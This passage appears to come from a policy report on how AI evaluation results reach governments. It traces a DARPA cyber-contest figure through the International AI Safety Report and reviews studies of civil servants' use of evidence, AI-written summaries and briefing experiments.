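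Without a public report, mistakes are also harder to find. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% on ExploitBench in its own assessment and at 24% in the Kimi K3 study six days later, and didn't explain the difference on the second page. There may be a good reason, such as a change in method, but outsiders can notice the discrepancy and ask about it. If an official told the president that a model had scored 24% when the NSA had measured 21%, only a few people with security clearances could object, and some of them would work for that official.

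The Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported in November that staff at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others thought closer contact might bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, but the arrangement would be less worrying if the centre also published its results, because the White House would then find it harder to change them unnoticed.

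The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. It also proposes that the standards agency, NIST, publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get new models early.

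Published criteria would make it harder for officials to reward friendly companies with early access, and would reveal nothing about how to attack a computer. The case for the assessors is less clear, because they would add time to a 30-day review and the research centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA. The assessors might catch a technical error before it reached the White House, but their work would be classified too, so Congress and the press would have no public text to compare with what officials said about it.

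## The International AI Safety Report and its summary for policymakers

In the cases so far, officials, contractors or companies chose what decision makers heard, often in private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises evidence for decision makers in public. It is a 220-page review of research on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how people might manage them, with a three-page executive summary for policymakers. Anyone can check the summary against the chapters, and the chapters against the studies they cite. Checking one hacking result this way turns up several mistakes, although the writers had no obvious reason to mislead anyone.

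### Who writes it and who may comment

The idea for the International AI Safety Report came from the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to an international review of the science. Britain, the host, asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

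Bengio is ultimately responsible for the text. The team has more than 30 members, mostly from universities, think-tanks and research groups. The published account of the process lists them and their employers, but not who chose them. Their senior advisers hold differing views on AI. Geoffrey Hinton has warned that it could wipe out humanity, while Arvind Narayanan has argued that it is a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the internet.

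Governments take part through an expert advisory panel, to which each participating country or organisation nominates a member. Panel members comment on a full draft, as do the senior advisers, civil society groups and AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The panel gives "technical feedback only", and the writers use comments "where appropriate", so a government can object to a sentence but can't remove it.

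Britain has closer ties to the report than most governments. AISI runs the secretariat jointly with Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, and supplies nine of the secretariat's 14 named staff. The British Crown owns the copyright. In AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the institute's chair listed the interim version as one of its three "products", alongside its safety tests and testing software. These ties give British officials no formal say over the content, but a secretariat may have some influence by organising the work, and the report also cites AISI's research.

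Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, because they want to inform policy rather than choose it. Leaving recommendations out is also practical, because China, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and Britain can all send an expert to review the evidence but would be unlikely to agree on what to do about it. Bengio tries to keep his own policy views separate from his role as chair. When he argued in an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that countries have a rational interest in an international agreement on AI, he was speaking as a researcher. The report does contain some advice, though nearly any government could accept it. The section on cyberattacks ends by saying that policymakers "must" balance rapid response, open research that helps defenders, and safeguards against the spread of attack tools.

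### One finding, from the contest to the press release

In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. Seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws, and together they found 54 of the planted flaws. DARPA first put the number planted at 70, which gave the 77% success rate that Cybersecurity Dive reported. It later corrected the number to 63, which raised the rate to 86%. The corrected figures are in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), one of the two sources that Bengio and colleagues cite for the result.

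The table follows the result through the Safety Report to its press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026).

| Text | Claim | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's announcement | Seven systems together found 54 planted flaws (77%, later corrected to 86%) | |
| Main text of the section | "One AI system" found 77% of the planted flaws | Seven systems became one; old percentage used |
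| Key points at the start of the section | An AI agent found 77% of flaws "in real software", placing it in the top 5% of over 400 teams | "Planted" dropped; ranking added, apparently from another contest |
| Executive summary | An AI agent found 77% of the flaws "present in real software" | Ranking dropped |
| Press release | An AI agent came in the top 5% of teams in "a major cybersecurity competition" | Percentage dropped; ranking restored |

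Even the winning system is unlikely to have found 54 flaws by itself. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that it was unavailable for every challenge in one program, which contained seven of the 63 flaws, so it would have had to find all but two of the others. Each of the seven teams had a budget of $135,000 for computing and AI models, so a minister who pictures a single agent will imagine something much cheaper than what DARPA tested.

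The phrase "present in real software" is a more serious error, because nobody knows how many flaws real software contains. DARPA could calculate a percentage only because its organisers had planted the flaws, and even they miscounted them. The systems also found 18 genuine flaws, an unknown share of the total.

The ranking almost certainly comes from *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025), which Bengio and colleagues cite elsewhere in the same section. In March 2025, Petrov and Volkov let AI agents compete against human teams at solving 20 hacking puzzles. The best agent solved 19 and came 20th of 403 teams, which seems to be the source of the top 5% figure. The ranking can't come from DARPA's contest, because only 42 teams entered it, all of them with AI systems.

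That ranking overstates the AI's ability. Of the 403 teams, 245 solved nothing, and the best agent was only in the top 13% of the rest. The organisers had also chosen puzzles that an agent could solve without connecting to another machine. A week later, in a larger contest where about two-thirds of the puzzles required such connections, the best agent solved 20 of 62 and came 859th of 8,129 teams.

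In the main text, Bengio and colleagues mention an AI system that finished in the top 3% of a high-school-level contest but solved nothing in a professional one. In the key points, they write only that AI systems "now score highly in cybersecurity competitions". In the shorter versions, they also don't mention that DARPA's contestants used conventional security tools such as fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes it crash. When Zhang and colleagues used fuzzing alone, aimed at the right part of each program, they found 34 of the 63 flaws.

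The combined claim soon spread. ComplexDiscovery's *2026 AI Safety Report Flags Escalating Threats* (2026) reported that an agent in DARPA's final had placed in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. The key points don't name DARPA, so the writer must have found the name in the main text, but attached it to the wrong ranking.

The press release's description of programming tasks has a similar problem. In their list of key developments, Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. In the press release, some of the tasks that agents can complete take "multiple hours". Both may be right, since agents can complete longer tasks at a lower success rate, but neither sentence gives the rate.

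These mistakes err in both directions. The outdated 77% understates what the systems achieved, while crediting it to one agent overstates what that agent did. The broad message that AI was getting good at finding flaws was correct, and it seemed understated two months later in light of Claude Mythos Preview. In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues also kept the important general caveat that test results don't reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk.

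So even independent writers with dozens of reviewers can distort a result as they shorten it. The changes in the British government's letter on Mythos and its press release on AISI's Trends Report suited the government, but some may likewise have been ordinary mistakes.

### Would government approval help?

AISI's chair wrote in 2024 that the Safety Report was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. The IPCC's rule for summaries is very different from the Safety Report's. Scientists draft a summary for policymakers, and government delegates then go through it line by line until they all agree. The scientists attend and can refuse wording that contradicts the full report, which governments accept as a whole without editing each line.

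Line-by-line approval can catch errors because some delegates look for reasons to reject a sentence. One of them might have asked which contest had 400 teams. The IPCC's best-known mistake, that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, appeared in a chapter of its 2007 report but not in the summary. This is only one case, and a shorter text has fewer places for errors, but summarising introduced errors about DARPA's contest.

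Governments can also use their veto to remove accurate findings. In Berlin in 2014, delegates cut several charts from an IPCC summary because the charts grouped countries' emissions by income, which some governments feared would affect climate negotiations. The charts stayed in the full report. Delegates at a similar meeting on AI might have argued for days over a sentence about state-backed hackers or open-weight models, and either China or the United States could have blocked it.

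Approval is also slow. The IPCC's last full assessment took from 2015 to 2023. The International AI Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026 and covered evidence published before December 2025, but parts of it were still out of date within weeks. It said larger studies were needed to confirm whether AI helps people develop biological weapons. The laboratory trial with novices came out that same month, too late to include. The report also said that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks with many stages. Ten weeks later, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed one. AISI's test network was undefended, so this didn't disprove the report's claim about real attacks, but the report's explanation for why such attacks had not happened was no longer convincing.

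The writers had already accepted that one edition a year was too few. They published an interim update in October 2025 and argued in an opinion piece that AI was "advancing far too fast for a single annual report", as Transformer noted. A second update, on safeguards, followed in November. Updates shorten the wait, but a testing institute will always report on a particular model sooner. The Safety Report is more useful for judging whether a new result is unusual, and this kind of background stays current for longer.

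The IPCC's method has a political advantage, because a government finds it harder to dismiss a sentence that its own delegates approved. But in December 2018, two months after governments approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report at the UN climate talks.

Governments have much less of a stake in the Safety Report than in an IPCC summary. Bengio and colleagues state that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. Politicians appear only in two forewords, under their own names. Narayan, the British AI minister, wrote about security, opportunity and growth. Ashwini Vaishnaw, an Indian minister, wrote about inclusion and fair access to computing power. Their messages are political, but readers can see who wrote them, whereas the finished text of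 an IPCC summary doesn't show which words came from scientists and which from delegates.

### Who backs it, and what it has changed

In a short notice about the second edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) say that 29 countries nominated a panel member. The Safety Report also lists 29 countries, and the United States isn't one of them. The United States had nominated a member for the first full edition, written mostly while Joe Biden was president. China nominated a member for both editions.

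Nominating an expert doesn't commit a government to anything, so the fact that the United States did not nominate one suggests that the Trump administration was unwilling to give the report even weak backing. But because the Safety Report doesn't require governments' approval, the second edition could come out without American support. Under the IPCC's rules, an objecting government could have delayed or weakened the summary. The drawback is that the government with the most power over frontier AI companies has no formal connection to the main international review of their products.

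It is hard to find a law or national strategy that anyone has traced to the Safety Report. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a web page, *International AI safety report 2026*, that outlines the findings and names the Australian contributors, but this mainly shows that officials had noticed the work. According to the press release, the findings would inform discussions at India's AI summit later in February. Bengio told Transformer that he didn't expect the summit to produce treaties but hoped it would help governments coordinate informally. Informal coordination leaves few traces, so the report could have influenced policy without being cited.

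Britain is a better test, because its institute runs most of the secretariat and its minister, Narayan, called the Safety Report "an essential tool for policymakers". In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may get stuck with measures that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A month later, Narayan's policy was still to wait for evidence of serious gaps in the law.

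This doesn't mean he ignored the Safety Report. He could have cited the first half of the dilemma to defend his policy, and a critic could have cited the second half against it. That is probably a drawback of making no recommendations. Governments with opposite policies can all welcome the report without having to explain why they aren't following it.

### Fixed items for reporting a test

Another way to keep summaries accurate is to standardise the test reports they draw on. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) warns that governments may otherwise rely on "incomplete, misleading, or selectively reported information". It lists seven elements of an evaluation: its target, the task, the system tested, the inputs, the method of judging outputs, the measurements and the analysis of the results. These elements include details such as the model's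 version, tools and computing budget, the baseline and the statistical uncertainty.

Carro and colleagues offer this as a way to describe and compare evaluations, not as a set of rules. Bengio and colleagues note that companies report their biological and chemical tests in varying detail, and sometimes withhold results because they are sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed reporting tiers for biological tests. A fixed list would have to allow for such secrecy, perhaps by letting testers give certain items only to officials. If the tests were classified, like those in the United States, outsiders might see none of the items.

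Fixed items would have helped with DARPA's result. The "system tested" entry would have read "seven systems, combined total", and the "task" entry would have read "find planted flaws". A writer who saw both would have been less likely to credit the result to one agent or to borrow a ranking from another contest. A "baseline" entry would have shown how much a conventional tool could find without a language model, although Zhang and colleagues measured that only after the contest.

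But people can still leave out details when they summarise a complete test report, as the British ministers' letter on Mythos showed. To prevent this, the rule would also have to cover summaries, so that anyone who quotes a score must give the system, the task and the main conditions. These details need not take much space. "Seven AI systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws" is shorter than the sentence in the executive summary.

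Even then, the summariser could choose which comparison to add. An official could try to alarm a minister by saying that the share of planted flaws found had risen from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier to 86%, or to reassure the minister by saying that fuzzing alone can find more than half of them.

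## How officials select and phrase evidence: studies inside government

The International AI Safety Report treated seven AI systems as one, even though its writers did not have to please a minister. Officials work under more pressure. They have deadlines, they need other departments to agree to their proposals, and their careers depend partly on getting those proposals accepted. Few researchers have studied how officials use evidence under these conditions. Four studies of British civil servants come close, one of which also included World Bank staff. They cover crime, overseas aid and the environment, not AI evaluations, so anything they suggest about AI testing is an inference.

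### Six months in a Whitehall team

In *Telling policy stories*, Stevens (2011), a professor of criminal justice, describes six months he spent in 2009 as an adviser in a team that worked on crime and social policy for the top of the British government. He drafted papers, went to meetings with other departments and wrote down what he saw as soon as he could. At the end he interviewed five colleagues.

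Stevens's colleagues believed in evidence and had more of it than they could use. He counted 15 kinds, including government data, think-tank reports, opinion polls and television. Several people cited *The Wire*, an American crime drama. Officials usually searched for evidence on Google. Little of it addressed policy makers' questions, such as what a measure would cost and whom it would hurt. They therefore had to choose, and they tended to pick evidence that would persuade other officials. They spent a lot of time on a draft's "narrative", meaning how firmly it led the reader to the proposed policy.

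Stevens had to write a short section on how much a social problem cost, and he included caveats because the academic estimates were very uncertain. His colleagues quickly removed them. He tried to restore some each time the document came back to him, and the arguments lasted for weeks. When an analyst in another department objected to the figures, the colleague in charge replied that they were reliable because an academic had produced them. The academic was Stevens, who would never have published them without the caveats. "We don't want to overclaim, but we need to sell the policy," the colleague told him. The published document gave a headline figure that had no evidence behind it but had appeared in an earlier government report. Some of the caveats were kept in an annex.

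Nobody involved set out to deceive anyone. The team leader thought the discussion of caveats was "verging on the philosophical" when the team had to decide what to do. Officials also often sent each other PowerPoint slides, which left little room to express doubt, and the team taught newcomers to make "killer charts" with so few categories that the reader could see the implied policy at a glance.

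*In Whitehall, academic research is far more likely to be used* (Stevens, 2011), a shorter article, gives the best example of officials anticipating a minister's wishes. At a meeting on sentencing, Stevens's colleagues discussed research on the effects of sending more people to prison. They agreed that imprisoning more people wasn't the best use of public money. But they concluded, ruefully, that the ministers and special advisers of the day would not welcome this finding, and left it out of their recommendations, so no minister had to reject it. Anyone who later compared the recommendations with the decision might have thought that the evidence supported the decision.

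Career incentives had a similar effect. One official had been working on a prominent policy when evidence emerged that it was failing. His boss joked that, as he was young, he should suggest looking at the policy again and see how far that took him. Ambitious officials also changed jobs often. A typical view was that they should stay in a job "never less than two years, never more than three", which gave them little time to learn a subject well enough to defend an awkward finding.

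Stevens studied one team, in a politically sensitive field, and says that officials may use evidence differently elsewhere. He also arrived with theories about how governments select evidence, and had a personal stake in the caveats that his colleagues deleted. But he looked for counter-examples, and found that officials did discuss evidence that challenged government policy. Such evidence appeared in some documents, but it never led to a new policy while he was there.

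### The same numbers under two labels

Officials can also misread the evidence before they try to persuade anyone. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) surveyed 2,878 development staff, 2,053 at the World Bank and 825 at the Department for International Development (DFID), which ran British overseas aid until 2020.

One task used a table of four numbers that was easy to misread. Such a table might show that 300 patients who used a skin cream got better and 100 got worse, while 100 patients who didn't use it got better and 20 got worse. Only 75% of the cream group improved, compared with 83% of the others. But a hasty reader will conclude that the cream works, because the largest number is for people who used it and recovered.

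Banuri and colleagues gave a fifth of their respondents a table of numbers about a skin cream. The rest saw the same numbers presented as a study of whether raising the minimum wage helped the poor. In the skin cream group, 65% read the table correctly, compared with 45% in the minimum wage group, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

Political views explain only part of the 20-point gap between the two versions. Respondents also said how much inequality they thought desirable, and those with extreme views were 6 or 7 percentage points less likely than those with neutral views to read the minimum wage table correctly when it contradicted them. Views on inequality made no difference with the skin cream. But by these estimates, people with neutral views also did far worse on the minimum wage, perhaps because they found a comparison of local economies harder to follow than a medical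 trial. The researchers tried to allow for this by accounting for how good each person thought the study was, which may not have been enough.

A second task changed only the wording. A disease was about to infect 12,000 people, and staff had to choose between two treatments. Some read that the first would save 4,000 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Others read that 8,000 people would die with the first treatment, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that everyone would. The expected number of survivors is 4,000 in every case. Only 22% of those who read about people being saved chose the gamble, compared with 65% of those who read about people dying. The versions weren't perfectly equivalent, because the first didn't say what would happen to the other 8,000 people under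 the first treatment. Students had given similar answers in the original experiment, published in 1981.

This matters for AI because a policy official who receives a slanted summary of a test may repeat the slant in their own writing without noticing it.

At a retreat for DFID economists, 81 people did both tasks alone in the morning, and 39 pairs repeated them after a discussion in the afternoon. Accuracy on the table rose by 12%, though practice could explain that, and the effect of the wording did not shrink. Banuri and colleagues suggest that working in pairs helped only with the table because it has a right answer, which one person can point out to the other, while the choice between treatments does not. If so, a second reader might catch an arithmetic mistake in a briefing but be swayed by its wording as much as the first.

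### When officials know what the minister wants

Ranil Dissanayake, a former DFID economist, put an experiment into a DFID staff survey in December 2017 to test whether a minister's known preference changes the advice officials give (*Essays in Decision-Making and Organizational Behaviour in Public Bureaucracies*, Oxford thesis, 2022). The survey went to 989 people, and 536 completed it.

Each official had to recommend whether to spend £35 million for education in a developing country on a better curriculum or on bonuses for teachers whose pupils did well. They saw trial results in a four-number table like the one about the skin cream, and one option was clearly more effective. A third of the officials also read that the minister had been praising the less effective option in interviews, a third read that she had been praising the more effective one, and the rest read nothing about her views.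 All of them knew that the aim was to improve learning.

Even with no minister involved, only 73% of these well-qualified officials recommended the better investment. Across the whole staff, the minister's preference made almost no difference.

A difference appeared only when Dissanayake separated staff by rank:

| Minister's view | Junior staff | Middle and senior managers |
|---|---|---|
| Backed the worse option | 16 points less likely to choose the better one | About 6 points more likely, which could easily be chance |
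| Backed the better option | 11 points less likely, which could be chance | About 5 points more likely, a small difference |

The 22-point gap between the two ranks in the first row is statistically significant by the usual standard, but the 16-point drop among junior staff is not quite significant. If the minister's view had no effect on them, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

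It is also unclear whether junior staff were trying to please the minister. If they had been, they should have done no worse when she backed the better option, but their estimated accuracy fell then too, and the two drops are statistically indistinguishable. Dissanayake suggests that mentioning a minister may make the task harder for people who rarely deal with one, and that reluctance to disagree adds to the effect. British ministers have almost no say in the promotion of junior officials, so any who feared for their careers were either mistaken about this or worried about what their managers might think (the joke that Stevens heard about was made by a manager).

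The result for managers is reassuring, because they normally check what junior staff write. But everyone in the experiment saw the trial's full results. In a real department, a manager may see only the draft, and can't restore a finding without knowing it was left out. Senior officials may also be no better than junior staff at resisting their own enthusiasm for a scheme, even if they are better at resisting a minister's. Stevens heard of a very senior official who used an evaluation with no control group to persuade several departments to pay for expanding a scheme the official favoured.

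### Specialists who put evidence in

*Knowledge brokering inside the policy making process* (Shaxson, Hood and colleagues, 2024) studies officials whose job is to get evidence into policy at Defra, the British department for the environment, food and farming. It draws on interviews with 20 serving officials, three former officials and two outside experts between 2019 and 2021.

Defra calls its scientists and analysts "evidence specialists". Most of them work inside policy teams and share their policy colleagues' meetings and priorities, but they answer to the department's Chief Scientific Adviser and Chief Analyst for the quality of the evidence. They turn vague policy questions into ones that research can answer, then commission the research, check it and explain it. They also question draft policies, for example by asking how someone calculated value for money or decided who would benefit.

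Providing evidence to policy colleagues involves a lot of selection. One analyst said that to give accurate and reasonable evidence, you need to know which policy a colleague is considering. A specialist who didn't ask would have to hand over all the evidence, though asking can look like fitting the evidence to the policy.

Keeping control of the evidence budget separate from policy teams seems to have mattered. After 2010, Defra's policy teams decided how much to spend on evidence, and when budgets fell they cut evidence spending disproportionately. From 2014 the Chief Scientific Adviser took back overall control. Money for evidence was still limited, and one team that asked for £1 million in a year got £150,000.

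The arrangement could also produce unwelcome findings. In 2016 the adviser and their counterpart for the whole government wrote a report challenging Defra's waste policy, which was politically unpopular and hard to publish. But one Defra scientist said the politics changed completely soon after it came out, around the time of the television series *Blue Planet*. The scientist thought the report had been about three years ahead of policy and had pushed the policy teams hard to produce a new strategy. Shaxson and colleagues think junior officials could not have done this, because it took two very senior people to work outside the usual system.

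These are mostly officials' accounts of their own work, which the researchers did not observe. Shaxson had also advised Defra on managing its evidence in the 2000s. More importantly, the researchers did not ask about dealings with ministers. Their study shows how good evidence can reach a policy team, but not whether its caveats remain after the final edits, the stage at which Stevens saw them disappear.

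### What should carry over to AI testing

The loss of caveats is the finding most likely to apply to AI. Caveats can be lost whenever a document has to persuade people and several editors want it shorter. AI test results also depend heavily on their caveats, such as whether anyone was defending the network in a hacking test. A minister who reads only the first page would miss any caveats moved to an annex.

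The effect of wording should carry over to AI evaluations too, because a reader who can't judge a test score has little else to rely on. But it may well be smaller. In the disease problem, the two treatments were equally good on average, so even a small effect of wording could decide the answer. An official deciding whether to propose an AI law has many other things to consider, including its cost and whether Parliament would pass it.

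Officials probably anticipate ministers' wishes on AI as well. Ministers repeatedly said in public that they preferred voluntary testing, so British civil servants almost certainly knew. Some may have left the case for compulsory testing out of a submission for the same reason that Stevens's colleagues left out their view of prison. No published draft confirms this, and AISI's letter to Andy Burnham shows that an unsettling judgement can reach a prime minister. Ministers' wishes are also harder to guess when the politics keep changing. An official who had learned to avoid talk of AI danger under one leader might have misjudged what the next one wanted.

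Other findings apply less well to AI evaluations. Stevens's colleagues could choose from thousands of books and articles, but when a company announces a new model, there may be only one government test and the company's own results. Officials then mostly choose among the findings of a single report, and they are less likely to come across a second study that shows what the first summary left out.

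Senior officials may also offer less protection against flawed summaries. A manager at DFID could work out from four numbers which education programme did better. To check a summary of an agent evaluation, a manager would need to know how many attempts the model had, what tools it used and what the testers counted as success. The junior official who wrote the draft may be the only person in the building who knows this.

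Defra's arrangement would address this if a department could find the people. AISI is small, and moving testers into policy teams would leave fewer to run tests. Defra's scientists can't easily switch from fisheries to waste, and an expert in testing AI for hacking ability may have just as much trouble with biology. Universities can review much of Defra's research, but not the AI tests that governments and companies keep private.

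The separate reporting line would be easier to copy. Unlike Jade Leung, who advised the Prime Minister while working at AISI, a specialist who reported to a department's chief scientific adviser would have no stake in AISI's tests and could question them if AISI shared the details.

The biggest difference is speed. The document that Stevens worked on went through weeks of argument, whereas British ministers published their letter on AI cyber attacks two days after AISI published its results. A short deadline gives colleagues less time to delete caveats, but also gives specialists less time to restore them. Defra's report on waste was still useful when the politics changed, but a three-year-old test of a frontier model would mainly be of historical interest. Most of what an official learned about AI tests would probably go out of date even within two years, the shortest time that Stevens's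 colleagues thought it sensible to stay in a job.

### Summaries written by AI

Officials can now use AI models to do some of the summarising. In January 2025 the British government announced a set of AI tools for civil servants, including Redbox, designed to help them summarise policy and prepare briefings. It is unclear how far policy teams rely on such tools when they write for ministers. Research on AI-written summaries has mostly looked at summaries of scientific papers, and none of the studies below tested summaries of AI evaluations.

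Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for summaries that dropped a quantity, so that a finding about some people seemed to apply to everyone; moved a result from the past tense to the present; or turned a finding into a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them did, rising to 80 when the researchers told it to avoid inaccuracies.

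For full medical articles, the odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were also nearly five times as high for the models as for the experts who write summaries for a medical digest. That comparison did not include Anthropic's Claude models, which had the best record on abstracts, with summaries that did not differ significantly from the originals. The test was also strict, because it counted a summary as broader if it changed "patients improved" to "patients improve". Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the evidence justified such changes.

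Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* offers two explanations for the exaggeration. Models may learn to exaggerate from their training texts, and the people who rate their answers during training may prefer ones that sound helpful and widely applicable. *Generics in science communication* (2026) adds that models rated sweeping scientific claims more highly than either experts or the public did, so models may not identify such claims as much of a problem.

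Repeated rewriting can make a text sound more certain. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) reports that models changed how certain a text sounded in up to 75% of cases, and that most were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to increase the certainty as to reduce it. With medical texts, the tendency to add certainty had grown by a further 13 to 20 percentage points by the fifth paraphrase. An AI test result may go through almost that many versions between the testers and a minister. The starting text also matters. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a small study of one model, found that the model usually took a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract rather than the discussion, at least in some fields. An official who gives a model only the executive summary of a test report could run into the same problem.

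Newer models do better on some tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about papers on microbes and cancer without inventing or distorting anything in 75 cases, although the true error rate could still be as high as about 4%. However, the larger models left out more than the smaller ones did. Omissions are harder for a busy reader to catch than false statements, because the missing information isn't there to check.

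The newest evidence concerns a slightly different task, telling a researcher whether anyone has already answered a question. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, used 40 questions that earlier research had left open, since they came from newly accepted papers. When asked for a yes or no, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra correctly classified 98% of them as unstudied. Only 8% of its ordinary answers said so plainly, and most suggested that earlier work had largely answered the question. All six leading systems had a similar gap between their yes-or-no answers and their ordinary ones, and across 22 models the more capable ones tended to have larger gaps.

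For example, an official might ask whether anyone has shown that AI can break into well-defended company networks. A model with this habit could reply that researchers have largely done so, and cite a real test in which nobody was defending the network. The official would get the wrong impression of what the test showed.

The models could often catch such mistakes when they checked the sources separately. Across the 40 questions, they claimed 43 times that a paper came close to answering the question, and 34 of these claims were wrong. When Zyskind had them check each paper on its own, they rejected 31 of the 34. Building the answer from the yes-or-no judgement and these checks raised Astra's rate of plain answers from 8% to 95%. Just asking the models to give their judgement first helped much less, because they still described the earlier work in the same misleading way.

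Policy teams could check a briefing the same way, by having a model compare each claim with the passage of the test report it relies on. They would need the full report, and someone would still have to decide which missing caveats the minister needs.

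## How far briefings change politicians' decisions: experiments

Stevens watched officials delete his caveats, but he couldn't tell whether a minister would have decided differently if the caveats had stayed. Experiments that randomly vary the information politicians receive can answer that kind of question. Most are about subjects such as veterans, taxes and schools. The information usually had some effect, but the effect was modest when politicians had to take a real action.

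### One-to-one briefings on real bills

The experiment closest to an official briefing a minister took place in a state legislature in the American South. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) describes the experiment, which involved 76 legislators and 16 real bills on veterans' affairs. For each legislator, Zelizer picked four of the bills at random and explained them in a private meeting on behalf of the legislature's veterans caucus (Niskanen Center, *Policymakers follow informed expertise*). A short printed report on each bill set out the current law, the problem, the proposed solution and the cost. Zelizer told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills, and did not discuss what other politicians or interest groups thought of them.

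The main measure was cosponsorship, in which a legislator publicly signs up to support a colleague's bill. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills that Zelizer had briefed them on and 8.1% of those he had not. This increase of two-thirds amounts to only about 16 extra signatures from 304 bill briefings. The rough 95% range for the difference is 1 to 10 percentage points.

Briefings could also reduce support. Legislators who heard about drafting flaws in one bill were less likely to cosponsor it or vote for it. This suggests they were responding to the content and not just to a visit from a friendly staffer, although the evidence comes from only one bill.

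The conditions were unusually good for a briefing. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and the legislature had abolished its veterans committee a few years earlier. Few politicians want to oppose a bill that helps veterans, and only one of the six bills that reached a full-chamber vote got any votes against it.

Zelizer also found that the briefings worked best on legislators who were already inclined to support a bill. They did not persuade those who were unlikely to support it, so better information widened the gap in support between the two groups.

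### A talk for Brazilian mayors

In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues tested whether research can change the policies a government carries out, which is a harder step than signing a bill. Their subjects were 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a convention in 2016. They invited 881, chosen at random, to a 45-minute talk on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The speaker presented the results of several trials, including one in Peru where simple letters raised payment by 10%, and gave out a printed summary.

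Only 38% of the invited mayors attended the talk. Interviewers telephoned the mayors and their tax officials 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited. In the control group, 31.7% of towns used reminders. Attending the talk raised that share by an estimated 10.3 percentage points.

Hjort and colleagues compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they hadn't, because mayors keen enough to attend might have sent reminder letters anyway. The invitation raised the use of reminders by only about four percentage points. They scaled this up to estimate the effect of attending, since some invited mayors stayed away. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from roughly zero to 21 points.

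It is unclear how much of this effect came from the research findings. Hjort and colleagues accept that a plain recommendation might have worked as well, and that some mayors may never have heard of reminder letters. The talk could also have made mayors think harder about tax collection in general, but they did not become more likely to offer financial rewards for paying on time, which is evidence against this explanation.

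The policy was cheap and uncontroversial, and the invitation came from an association the mayors trusted. The mayors could also act on their own authority, whereas a British minister who wants to make AI testing compulsory has to get a bill through Parliament.

### How far a result moves a belief

Before evidence can change a decision, it usually has to change what somebody believes. Economists often describe this with a simple equation:

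new belief = old belief + *k* × (new result − old belief)

Someone who ignores the result has a *k* of 0, and someone who replaces their old belief with the result has a *k* of 1. In theory, *k* should be closer to 1 the less sure the person was beforehand and the more precise the new study is.

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues measured *k* among 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors. The officials guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores, and then saw the result of a real trial. Their average *k* was about 0.37 in the first round. An official who expected an effect of 0.5 and saw a result of 0.1 would typically revise their estimate to about 0.35. But 28% of the officials did not change their estimates.

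The officials gave more weight to larger trials, but not nearly enough. One trial had about 11 times as many participants as another. By the standard theory, the ratio of *k* to 1 − *k* should have been about 11 times as high for the larger trial, but it was only 1.8 times as high.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found similar problems among 400 government officials, aid staff and researchers, recruited mainly through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Senior politicians often have no time to read research and rely on briefings from people like these. Vivalt and Coville asked participants to predict how much a programme would raise school enrolment, then showed each participant made-up results that were better or worse than their prediction, with wide, narrow or no confidence intervals.

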